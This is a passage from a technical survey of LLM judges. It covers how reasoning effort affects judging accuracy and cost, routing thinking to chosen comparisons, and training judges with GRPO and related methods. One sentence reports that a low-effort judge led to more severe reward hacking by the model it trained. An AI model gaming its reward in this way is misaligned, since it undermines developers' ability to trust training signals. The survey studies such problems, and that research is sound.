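The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because the two Qwen models went from no thinking to thinking, while the Claude models went from one very high effort setting to an even higher one. A judge that already thinks at length has less to gain from thinking longer, however strong it is. GPT-5.5, one of the most accurate judges, gained 1.4 points between medium and extra-high effort, more than Qwen3.5-397B gained from turning thinking on.

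Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested a strong judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the whole range. They gave it complete records of computer tasks, some with hundreds of steps. For every step, it had to identify which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They compared its labels with human labels using macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that counts rare labels as heavily as common ones.

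Sol averaged 74.8 without reasoning, 81.5 at high effort and 82.0 at maximum effort. Going from high to maximum added only half a point, much like the small gains of the Claude judges, but going from no reasoning to maximum added 7.2. Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the same family, gained 3.7 and 4.7 points. Sol, the largest of the three, gained the most, although it also started below Terra, which scored 77.2 without reasoning.

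Nearly all of Sol's improvement came from recognising when a subgoal was complete, where its score rose from 67.8 to 94.3. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9. With more reasoning, Sol more readily assumed that a task could be done. It marked 9.7% of subgoals as infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, while human annotators marked 15.3%. A developer who looked only at the average score would miss this tendency, which would matter a great deal in a judge meant to catch agents attempting impossible tasks.

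Thinking at low effort sometimes gave worse results than not thinking at all. Terra scored 77.2 without thinking and 75.6 at low effort, and it did not clearly exceed its original score until extra-high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit may cut the reasoning short. A judge that shows no benefit at low effort may therefore still benefit from thinking at higher effort.

### Paying for effort in proof grading

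*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) describes one case in which more effort did not improve the judging, even though the task was mathematical. The judges read an Olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof, then graded the proof. Grayzel measured how often their pass or fail decisions matched a human expert's on 200 proofs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the expert on 84.0% of proofs at both its default setting and high effort. High effort increased its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the cost of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten decisions changed, but as many became wrong as became right.

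GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. Grayzel measured this on a different set of 200 proofs, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable. Gemini's default also already included substantial reasoning, while GPT-OSS began with very little. Marking every proof as wrong would have produced 71.5% agreement on Gemini's sample, which suggests that GPT-OSS at minimal effort may have been close to useless.

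The reference solution may explain why Gemini reached its limit early. A judge with a correct proof can compare the candidate with it, so it has less to work out. Grayzel gives a similar explanation for why cheap judges did so well in the study, but makes no claim about proofs graded without a reference.

### What a verdict costs

Estimates of the cost of thinking differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. For Qwen3-4B, one study puts the increase at 1.8 times and the other at about 6. The lower figure counts all computation, including reading the prompt and both responses, which costs the same in either mode. The higher one counts only generated tokens. Computation for output alone rose between 3.6 and 7.3 times in the first study, so the two roughly agree. (The first study's absolute figures look wrong, since they give the same reading cost for a 0.6B model as for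 a 4B one, so only the ratios are usable.)

The bill therefore depends as much on the length of the material as on the length of the reasoning. Sol read about 145,000 tokens per computer task and wrote between 2,000 and 12,000. Moving from no reasoning to maximum effort multiplied its output by almost six but raised the total bill only from $189 to $250. A proof is short by comparison, so Gemini's bill grew almost in line with its reasoning. Thinking adds relatively little to the bill when the judge has to read a long record anyway, but a lot when it compares two short answers.

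Effort settings are also a poor guide to how much a model will think. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 716 thinking tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high. Medium effort cost more and was slightly more accurate. Differences between companies' models are even larger. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with thinking on and found that average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. A finding that thinking doesn't help is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many thinking tokens the model used.

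A small model at high reasoning effort can be better value than a large one at medium or default effort. On the computer tasks, Terra at maximum effort scored 80.9 for $155, while Sol at medium effort scored 80.1 for $199. In proof grading, GPT-OSS at its highest setting agreed with the experts at least as often as Gemini at its default, and cost $0.32 per 200 proofs, about 1/22 of Gemini's price. GPT-OSS's 87.5% agreement on the sample Gemini also graded was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%.

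Training a small judge can also save money. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on judgments from stronger models, then trained it briefly with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, and judging the full benchmark still cost $1.36. GPT-5.5 reached 89.5% but cost $45.44. The accuracy gap was wider on a set of deceptive cases, where the small judge scored 60.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.3%.

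Benchmark accuracy may also understate how much reasoning effort helps when a judge's verdicts are used to train another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports more severe reward hacking with a low-effort judge than with a medium-effort one.

### Choosing which comparisons get thinking

If thinking helps on only some comparisons, a developer can save money by using it only for those. When the categories are known in advance, a fixed rule is enough, such as using thinking for code but not for casual chat. Otherwise, a *router* can decide whether to use thinking for each comparison. Zhang and colleagues built one called RACER.

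Their router is a small neural network that takes an embedding (a list of numbers summarising a text) of the prompt and of each response, and outputs a probability of switching thinking on. To train it, the researchers ran the judge with and without thinking on 40,000 labelled pairs, half of them maths and code, and recorded which verdicts were correct and how many tokens each used.

Let z be a comparison and let a be the router's choice, 1 for thinking and 0 for not thinking. The reward r(z, a) is 1 if the resulting verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The cost c(z, a) is measured relative to a non-thinking verdict, which costs 1. For a budget C, the router solves:

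maximise the average of r(z, a), subject to the average of c(z, a) ≤ C

The limit applies to the average, so the router can spend heavily on one comparison if it saves on others. The standard way to handle such a limit is to put a price λ on each unit of cost. Thinking is then worthwhile for a comparison when

P(correct with thinking) − P(correct without) > λ × (extra cost of thinking)

During training, λ rises when the router overspends and falls towards zero when the budget is generous.

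Switching on thinking only where it improves accuracy can save compute. Suppose thinking takes 10 times as much compute as not thinking. It raises accuracy by 12 points on maths, which makes up 30% of the comparisons, and changes nothing elsewhere. Thinking about every comparison raises average accuracy by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points and takes 10 times the compute of never thinking. Thinking only about maths gives the same gain with 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 times the compute.

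| Policy (invented figures) | Share with thinking | Average cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always think | 100% | 10.0 | 3.6 points |
| Think on maths only | 30% | 3.7 | 3.6 points |
| Think on a random 30% | 30% | 3.7 | 1.1 points |
| Imperfect router | 31% | 3.8 | 2.9 points |

The imperfect router finds 80% of the maths comparisons and wrongly sends 10% of the others to thinking mode. It still improves accuracy far more than random selection does, with nearly the same compute. If thinking lowered accuracy by 2 points outside maths, thinking on every comparison would raise average accuracy by only 2.2 points, and the maths-only rule would raise it more with less compute.

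Zhang and colleagues used a routing method called RACER to choose between Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that had learned to reason through distillation. The ordinary model scored 67.3%, and the reasoning model scored 79.9% with 4.1 times the compute. RACER scored 79.4% with about twice the ordinary model's compute and 80.9% with 2.9 times. Choosing at random scored 73.0% with 2.4 times. With Qwen3 judges and a compute budget of 4, RACER beat the best of three earlier routing methods by 0.6 to 1.1 points, so most of the saving comes from routing itself and comparatively little from RACER's way of doing it.

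Asking the judge model whether to use thinking mode failed. When asked in non-thinking mode whether it needed to reason carefully about a comparison, each Qwen3 model answered yes more than 99% of the time.

A trained router may choose poorly when new comparisons differ from those it learned on. RACER tries to prepare for this by optimising for the worst case among datasets similar to its training data. In practice, it gives extra weight to training comparisons that the judge gets wrong under the router's current choices. With the setting used for the main benchmarks, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. A similar adjustment gives extra weight to expensive comparisons, so the router is less likely to exceed its budget. In a separate test on unfamiliar and more expensive data, this cost adjustment kept spending within the limit but lowered accuracy. The researchers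 switched it off for the main benchmarks, so those results don't show that RACER can guarantee a budget on unfamiliar data.

The reported compute also leaves out the router. Its embeddings come from a model with 4 billion parameters, which has to process the prompt and both responses before the judge starts. For a 1.7B judge, this could take more compute than a verdict without thinking. The overhead matters much less when the judge is large.

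*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) avoids a separate router. Its reward model learns to name the better response in its first token, and its confidence in that verdict helps determine whether it then reasons at length. An advantage is that the probabilities are available before reasoning can concentrate them on one answer. However, the method relies on the model being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and overconfident judges are often sure of their mistakes. A developer would have to set the confidence threshold using labelled comparisons, and the model would still skip the extra reasoning that might have corrected a confident mistake.

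## Training a judge's reasoning with reinforcement learning

Besides switching on thinking mode, a developer who has labelled comparisons can train the judge on judging itself. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect prompts with two responses each and a label for the better one.
2. Optionally, fine-tune the judge on a stronger model's reasoning, so that it starts with a workable way of comparing responses.
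3. Have the judge write several chains of thought about each pair, each ending in a verdict.
4. Reward each chain according to its verdict.
5. Update the weights so that the better-rewarded chains become more likely, then sample new chains from the updated judge.
6. Swap the order of the responses and check whether the verdicts change.

### Why a preference label is enough

When a label marks the better of two responses, a program can easily check a judge's verdict by comparing it with the label. This works even for responses whose quality no program can check directly, such as condolence letters. Developers can therefore train judges with the same methods they use to train models on maths.

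In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses whose labels should be correct by construction. For 17,000 user prompts, a model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected response. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected response had a wrong final answer.

Human preference labels are not guaranteed to be correct. If 70% of people prefer response A and the dataset records one person's choice, the label will be B 30% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite is then rewarded on only 70% of such pairs and penalised for a reasonable verdict on the rest. The label also doesn't show whether the preference for A was narrow or clear. Random disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but shared tastes don't, so if annotators tend to like long answers, the judge learns to prefer them.

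An outcome reward depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful comparison. This matters more for judging than for maths, because a guess between two responses is right half the time.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since almost any chain earns it on an easy pair. Training has to measure whether a chain did better than expected on that particular pair. Older algorithms train a second model to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most reasoning judges use, avoids this. As Lambert explains, it samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the group's average. The result is called the advantage:

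advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge writes eight chains about one pair and six reach the right verdict. A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.75. The variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which makes the population standard deviation 0.433. Each right chain has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong chain has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. (Lambert's example code uses the sample standard deviation, which would give +0.54 and −1.62.)

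Training then makes every token in the right chains more likely and every token in the wrong chains less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Two limits keep the updates small. The first stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the chain was sampled. The second penalises the judge for drifting from its starting model.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating a chain's advantage when rewards are right-or-wrong. A right chain's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong chains to right ones, and a wrong chain's advantage is the negative square root of the ratio of right chains to wrong ones.

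| Right chains out of 8 | Advantage of each right chain | Advantage of each wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. This is useful when one chain finds an error that the other seven missed, but harmful when the label is wrong. If six of the eight chains choose the response most people would prefer but the annotator chose the other, the two chains that agree with the annotator each get a weight of +1.73.

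The formula also gives the same value whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1, because the mean and standard deviation change to match. Whitehouse's team nevertheless reported slightly worse results after adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench, though it rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. Unless replies without a readable verdict were rewarded differently, these changes are probably chance variation between training runs. Gaps of two or three points between other judges may be chance too.

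### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight chains are right or all eight are wrong, every chain's reward equals the mean, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. In practice, software adds a tiny number to the denominator, so the advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the eight chains.

Unanimous groups become more common as the judge improves. If each chain independently has a probability p of being right, all eight agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.95. Smaller groups are unanimous more often, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) also shows. With the five chains per pair used for J1, all five agree 59% of the time when p is 0.9.

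One remedy is dynamic sampling, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes as discarding unanimous groups and replacing them with mixed ones. But more mixed groups don't guarantee a better model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy rose significantly in four of the five settings where the model was expected to fail on most of the candidate prompts, and in none of the seven where it was expected to succeed on most. A judge gets about half of its pairs right by guessing, so if the same pattern holds for judges, such a filter would rarely help them.

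Very hard pairs cause a different problem by adding noise to the updates. A judge that can't tell which response is better has to guess, so some guesses in the group are right and others wrong, and training reinforces whichever reasoning chains happened to end in a right guess. This differs from a maths problem far beyond a model's ability, where every attempt fails and the model learns nothing.

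Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each pair counts. In a group where seven of eight chains are right, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group. Without the division, they would add up to only 44%. Lambert describes this extra weight on nearly unanimous groups as a bias, and some developers remove the division. However, the judge then also learns less from hard prompts on which only one attempt succeeds.

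### Earlier ways to train a judge's reasoning

Before using GRPO, developers trained judges to reason in other ways. In some of the first methods, a stronger model wrote critiques, and the judge learned both to imitate them and to score responses. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods work only if good critiques are available.

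Self-taught methods removed the need for a stronger model. The judge generates its own reasoning chains, and the developer fine-tunes it on those that reach the right verdict. Because the training data leaves out chains that reach the wrong verdict, the judge never learns which kinds of reasoning to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the failures. It trains the judge on a right chain and a wrong chain about the same pair, making the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. Developers usually generate these chains in large batches, so the judge may be learning from mistakes it no longer makes. With GRPO, the chains come from the current judge or a very recent version of it.

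These older methods are useful as controls. Reinforcement learning should beat not only a prompted model but also cheaper training on the same labels.

### J1: reinforcement learning without a distilled start

Whitehouse's team trained J1 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without starting from distilled reasoning. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Its reasoning chains settled at around 500 tokens, shorter than those of many thinking models.

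The researchers compared J1 with the prompted Llama models and with EvalPlanner, an earlier Llama judge trained with two rounds of DPO on the same 22,000 pairs. One benchmark they used, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has a part with human preferences from Chatbot Arena and a part where one response is objectively correct.

| Judge | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
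|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

Averaged over the five columns, the 70B version of J1 beat the prompted model by 8.0 points. EvalPlanner had already made most of that gain, 6.6 points, with the same data and without GRPO. At 8B, J1 gained 10.7 points and EvalPlanner only 4.6, so reinforcement learning seems to have helped the small judge much more than the large one. The RewardBench column slightly favours J1, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of J1 to keep.

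The 70B judge improved by 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preferences. This fits its training data, in which the rejected response gave a wrong answer or answered a different instruction. Labels known to be correct from how the pairs were built avoid the noise of human opinion, but the judge learns less from them about what people prefer.

J1 also beat Llama models that had learned to reason from 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. On JudgeBench, the 70B version of J1 scored 60.0%, while the 70B Llama model scored 46.0%. J1 therefore learned something from practice at judging that the Llama models had not learned from general practice at reasoning. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, still beat J1 on every reported score except RewardBench.

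The wording of the starting prompt mattered little. One prompt was to think about criteria and, where useful, a reference answer, and another was to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. After training, the 8B judges scored 85.7% and 85.8% on RewardBench, and neither was consistently better on the other benchmarks.

The study shows that training improved the verdicts, but not how much of the improvement depends on the reasoning, because it doesn't include a scalar reward model trained on the same 22,000 pairs or a judge trained on them to answer without reasoning.

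### Position bias, and judging responses one at a time

Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't remove position bias. The prompted 8B model changed its verdict on 44.1% of the PPE correctness pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. After J1 training with each pair in one random order, the rate was 36.7%, and training on both orders left it almost unchanged at 36.8%. It fell to 28.7% only when the judge had to be right in both orders to earn the reward.

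On JudgeBench, the prompted model was 67.4% accurate with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the stricter reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap halved but changed direction, so training apparently replaced a strong preference for one position with a weaker preference for the other.

Whitehouse's team also trained a pointwise version, which scores each response from 0 to 10. As with scalar models, the training data consisted of pairs, and the judge received the reward if it gave the chosen response the higher score. Scoring responses separately rules out position bias but allows ties.

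The pointwise judges were more consistent than the pairwise judges, but no better at telling which response was correct. The 8B pointwise judge was right on 53.8% of PPE correctness pairs and the best 8B pairwise judge on only 43.9%, but the pairwise judge had to be right in both orders. If a coin toss settles the pointwise judge's ties, its accuracy is 58.5%, while the pairwise judge averages 58.3% across the two orders. At 70B the figures are about 71.9% and 72.6%.

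Averaging several scores reduces ties, as it does for prompted judges. The 70B pointwise judge scored 57.8% on PPE overall with one chain per response and 70.0% with the average of 32. The pairwise judge scored 70.4% with a majority vote over 32 chains, so the two formats perform almost equally well with enough sampling.

### Reward Reasoning Models: what reasoning adds to training

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) ran one of the comparisons missing from J1. They used GRPO to train judges to reason, and also trained a judge called DirectJudge to answer immediately, using the same starting models and data.

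Training started from Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had already learned to reason through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The full dataset had about 420,000 pairs. Some came from existing preference datasets, GPT-4o labelled 80,000, and a program labelled another 180,000 by checking the answers. A correct verdict received a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to J1's rewards of 1 and 0.

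On RewardBench, the 7B reasoning judge scored 82.2% and DirectJudge scored 80.2%. At 32B the scores were 91.2% and 90.4%. Reasoning raised accuracy on maths and code from 79.5% to 90.0% at 7B and from 90.9% to 98.3% at 32B, but it lowered the 7B score on safety by 4.8 points and the 32B score on harder chat by 4.0. The overall gain was larger on PandaLM, a test set with human labels covering qualities such as clarity, where reasoning added 2.6 points at 7B and 2.1 at 32B.

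As with thinking mode, gains are large where there is something to verify, and results are mixed elsewhere. The 7B judge's training mix excluded program-labelled pairs, so its gain on maths and code didn't depend on them.

This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning but not that of reinforcement learning, because the main results leave out the distilled Qwen models' accuracy before training. Guo's team do report that the 7B judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose steadily during training, so training helped. They also counted keywords in the 32B judge's reasoning and found words associated with self-checking in 63% of its outputs, compared with 53% for the starting model. This change in style may or may not have improved the verdicts.

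On the pairs that GPT-4o labeled, the judge earned its reward by agreeing with GPT-4o, so it was partly learning to copy another model's verdicts.

A judge trained to reason may keep some of the benefit even when it doesn't write its reasoning down. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained a judge of images and text first on a small set of distilled examples, then with GRPO on the examples it had got wrong. The trained judge still beat earlier reward models when it answered without writing out its reasoning. A developer who needs verdicts that take little compute could therefore train the judge with reasoning and then switch it off, but would have to measure accuracy in that mode.

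Guo's team also used knockout tournaments to choose the best of many responses with a pairwise judge. A tournament among 32 responses takes 31 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 496. In a test with eight answers to each maths problem, the tournament's choice was right 90.0% of the time with the 32B judge. Converting the results of many comparisons into chess-style Elo ratings raised this only to 90.3%.

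### Think-J: separating the start from the reinforcement learning

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of the initial distillation and the reinforcement learning separately. They chose 707 difficult and varied preference pairs and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning for each, keeping only the short explanation that follows its long chain of thought. They fine-tuned the judge on these examples, then trained it on human preference data with either GRPO or a method based on DPO.

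The table shows overall RewardBench accuracy after training on HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reasoning | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Distilled start only | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Supervised training on verdicts | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Supervised training on correct chains | 74.8 | 79.8 |
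| Scalar (Bradley-Terry) model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

For Llama, GRPO without the distilled start reached 80.8%, 12.0 points above the model prompted to answer immediately. The distilled start alone added 7.7 points, and the two together added 15.3. GRPO added only 7.6 points after the distilled start, so the judge could also have learned from GRPO part of what it learned from the distilled examples.

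Distilling reasoning before reinforcement learning can also hurt performance. When Huang's team kept DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning chains instead of only the explanations, GRPO reached 78.7%, less than it did without distillation. Chen and colleagues also distilled reasoning before applying reinforcement learning to RM-R1. *Think-RM* (2025), by contrast with Huang's team, deliberately kept the longest correct chain for each pair.

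Supervised training on correct chains did slightly worse than distillation alone for both models, which suggests that learning from wrong chains matters. Using fresh chains seems to matter less, because the DPO-based method reached 83.2% for Llama and 83.3% for Qwen, within two points of GRPO. J1's small lead over EvalPlanner at 70B also suggests that fresh chains matter less.

Some of the gain over a prompted model may come from learning to answer in the required format. Huang's team subtracted 0.5 from the reward when a verdict was badly formatted. Without this penalty, their 32B judge scored 79.4% instead of 90.5%. Formatting errors may also explain why Llama's score fell from 68.8% to 58.8% when it was prompted to reason. But Whitehouse's team saw no benefit from rewarding the format, so the effect depends on the model and the prompt.

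The comparison with scalar models is hard to interpret. With Llama, the scalar model nearly tied with Think-J overall but scored 91.8% on maths and code, against Think-J's 77.8%. With Qwen, the scalar model scored 61.4% on maths and code, against Think-J's 80.4%. Both scalar models learned from the same data by the same method, so the 30-point difference between them suggests that the baseline is unstable. Huang's team also reported whichever of their two training methods scored higher, which slightly favours Think-J.

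The Think-J paper tested the effect of poor labels by dividing the preference dataset HH-RLHF into four groups by estimated quality. On the two better groups, a scalar model matched or beat Think-J. On the two worse groups, the scalar model did worse than random guessing, while Think-J's performance stayed fairly stable.

GRPO itself may explain this. The Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients on pairs where the model's confident prediction contradicts the label, and many of these pairs will be mislabelled. With GRPO, if every chain's verdict contradicts the label, the group has no effect because it is unanimous. The rule that wastes computation on easy pairs therefore also protects the judge from some of the worst labels, though a wrong label still does damage when the chains are split.

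### Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning: more than right or wrong

Feng and colleagues think a right-or-wrong reward is a poor fit for preferences. It doesn't reflect how strongly the judge favours one response over the other, which the Bradley-Terry model was designed to capture. Their method, Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning (DWRL), adds written reasoning to a Bradley-Terry model.

The judge sees one response at a time and writes a critique. It is then asked a question such as "Is this response good?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. The judge never has to write a number or a verdict, so it can't get the format wrong. If p⁺ is the average score of the chosen response over several critiques and p⁻ is that of the rejected one, then:

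P(chosen preferred to rejected) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

The goal of training is to raise this probability, and two weights follow mathematically. The first applies to the whole pair and equals p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻), the probability the judge assigns to the wrong preference. If the chosen response scores 0.6 and the rejected one 0.3, the weight is 0.33. Swapping the scores makes it 0.67, so the pair counts twice as much.

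The second weight applies to each critique. Suppose four critiques of the chosen response lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing each by their total of 2.4 gives 0.375, 0.292, 0.208 and 0.125. Subtracting the average share of 0.25 gives advantages of about +0.13, +0.04, −0.04 and −0.13. For the rejected response the signs are reversed, so critiques that made it look good become less likely. A plain reward would give four correct verdicts the same score and provide no training signal, but DWRL still favors the critiques that supported the label more strongly.

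Feng's team compared DWRL with GRPO and an ordinary scalar model on three datasets, using four small Llama and Qwen models without first training them on another model's outputs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model scored 67.4% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 63.4% on instruction following and 80.4% on maths. On the same three datasets, a pairwise GRPO judge scored 65.3%, 53.4% and 50.2%, and DWRL scored 72.2%, 65.2% and 84.2%.

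In a further test with Llama-3.2-3B, the judge benefited from reasoning mainly when that reasoning had been trained. A scalar model scored 77.2% on maths. Adding critiques from the untrained Llama model raised this to 78.1%, and DWRL reached 81.6%. On the other two datasets, the untrained critiques changed accuracy by less than a point, while DWRL beat the ordinary scalar model by 1.3 and 2.7 points. Without the weight on the whole pair, DWRL fell to 62.1% on maths, so the reasoning could not replace the Bradley-Terry objective.

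The poor results for GRPO are harder to accept as a general finding. J1 started from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, also without a distilled start, and improved on every benchmark. A score of 50% on maths pairs suggests that something went wrong in training or in the output format, particularly since Feng's team raised any score below 50% to 50%. They argue that the missing distilled start didn't cause the poor results, because the published 7B RM-R1, which had one, scored only 55.0% on the same maths pairs. However, they gave RM-R1 a simpler prompt than the one it was trained with. They also don't report how the prompted models scored before training, so it is unclear whether GRPO failed to help or made the judges worse.

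The choice of test data probably explains part of the disagreement. Each of Feng's scalar models was trained and tested on similar pairs, so it could learn cues specific to that dataset. J1 was tested on benchmarks unlike its training data, where such cues are less useful. In Guo's results, which model did better depended on the test. Skywork-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter scalar model, beat Guo's 32B reasoning judge on RewardBench, by 94.3% to 91.2%. But when both had to pick the best of 32 answers to maths, science and general knowledge questions, the scalar model picked a correct answer 55.8% of the time and the reasoning judge 77.4%. Lambert still concluded in 2026 that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on the standard benchmarks.

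DWRL may also be more vulnerable to bad labels than GRPO. It gives the most weight to pairs where the judge disagrees with the annotator, and it still learns from them when every critique favors the response the annotator rejected. Feng's team didn't test the effect of label quality. A developer with noisy preference data would need to run that test before choosing DWRL over a plain right-or-wrong reward.

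## Choosing between free-form reasoning and a structured template

Rewarding a judge model for the right verdict doesn't specify how it should reach that verdict. The developer can let the model reason in any order, or write a prompt that fixes the steps, such as listing criteria, weighting them and then comparing. In the J1 experiments, two differently worded prompts gave almost the same accuracy after training, but both left most of the reasoning to the model. RM-R1 and Think-RM, both from 2025, differ much more, since RM-R1 prescribes steps and Think-RM uses free-form reasoning.

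### The steps in RM-R1's template

Chen and colleagues first have the judge classify the task as "chat" or "reasoning". Chat covers open-ended conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help. Reasoning covers maths, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference.

For a chat task, the judge then:

1. writes criteria suited to this particular question
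2. gives each criterion a weight and justifies the choice
3. compares the two responses on the criteria, quoting or summarising them
4. names the better response.

For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. The same idea cut GPT-4's marking errors on elementary maths in 2023. For a chat task, the judge doesn't have to score each response on each criterion or add up the weighted scores, so the verdict need not follow from the weights.

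To teach the template, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for about 8,700 preference pairs. Claude reached the wrong verdict on roughly a quarter of them, mostly harder chat pairs. For those, they gave OpenAI's o3 the failed reasoning and the right answer, and had it write a corrected version. They trained the judge on these examples, then on 64,000 more pairs with reinforcement learning.

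RM-R1 gives the example of a user who typed "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A was a bare list of 11 symptoms. Response B explained the disease, described seven symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor. A judge trained without the distilled examples weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%, and chose A for its long, tidy list. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%. It criticised A for including skin lesions and vision loss, which it judged atypical of the disease, and chose B, which was labelled as the better response.

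Chen and colleagues present this as evidence of RM-R1's high-quality rubrics. But both judges followed the template, so the example illustrates the effect of distillation. The winning judge's medical reasoning is also questionable. Its rubric puts accuracy first, but that doesn't give the judge the knowledge to check it. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and jaundice and swollen hands and feet, which only A lists, are among the disease's best-known signs.

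### Where RM-R1's improvement comes from

The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning, free-form | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
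| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + classing the task | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Free-form reinforcement learning accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points of total improvement, or about two thirds. The template added 1.3 points (0.6 from rubrics and 0.7 from classifying the task), and distillation added 0.6.

This fits badly with the researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. They write that it "slightly improves" harder chat and reasoning, but it raised those scores by 7.2 and 8.1 points, more than any later step did. The other steps did add a further 1.9 points, however, and reinforcement learning alone made the judge worse on ordinary chat, where only distillation brought accuracy back to near its starting level.

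The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Distillation came last, after the judge had already learned much of the same thing from reinforcement learning. In a separate test, a judge trained by distillation alone scored 89.0%, 3.2 points above the original model and half a point below free-form reinforcement learning.

Asking the judge for rubrics on every task slightly lowered its accuracy on maths and code. Having it solve those problems itself instead of writing rubrics raised that accuracy by 2.1 points, the template's largest single gain. Rubrics raised accuracy by only half a point on ordinary chat, or about two of 358 pairs, and by one point on harder chat, or about five of 456. Gains this small could easily disappear in a second training run.

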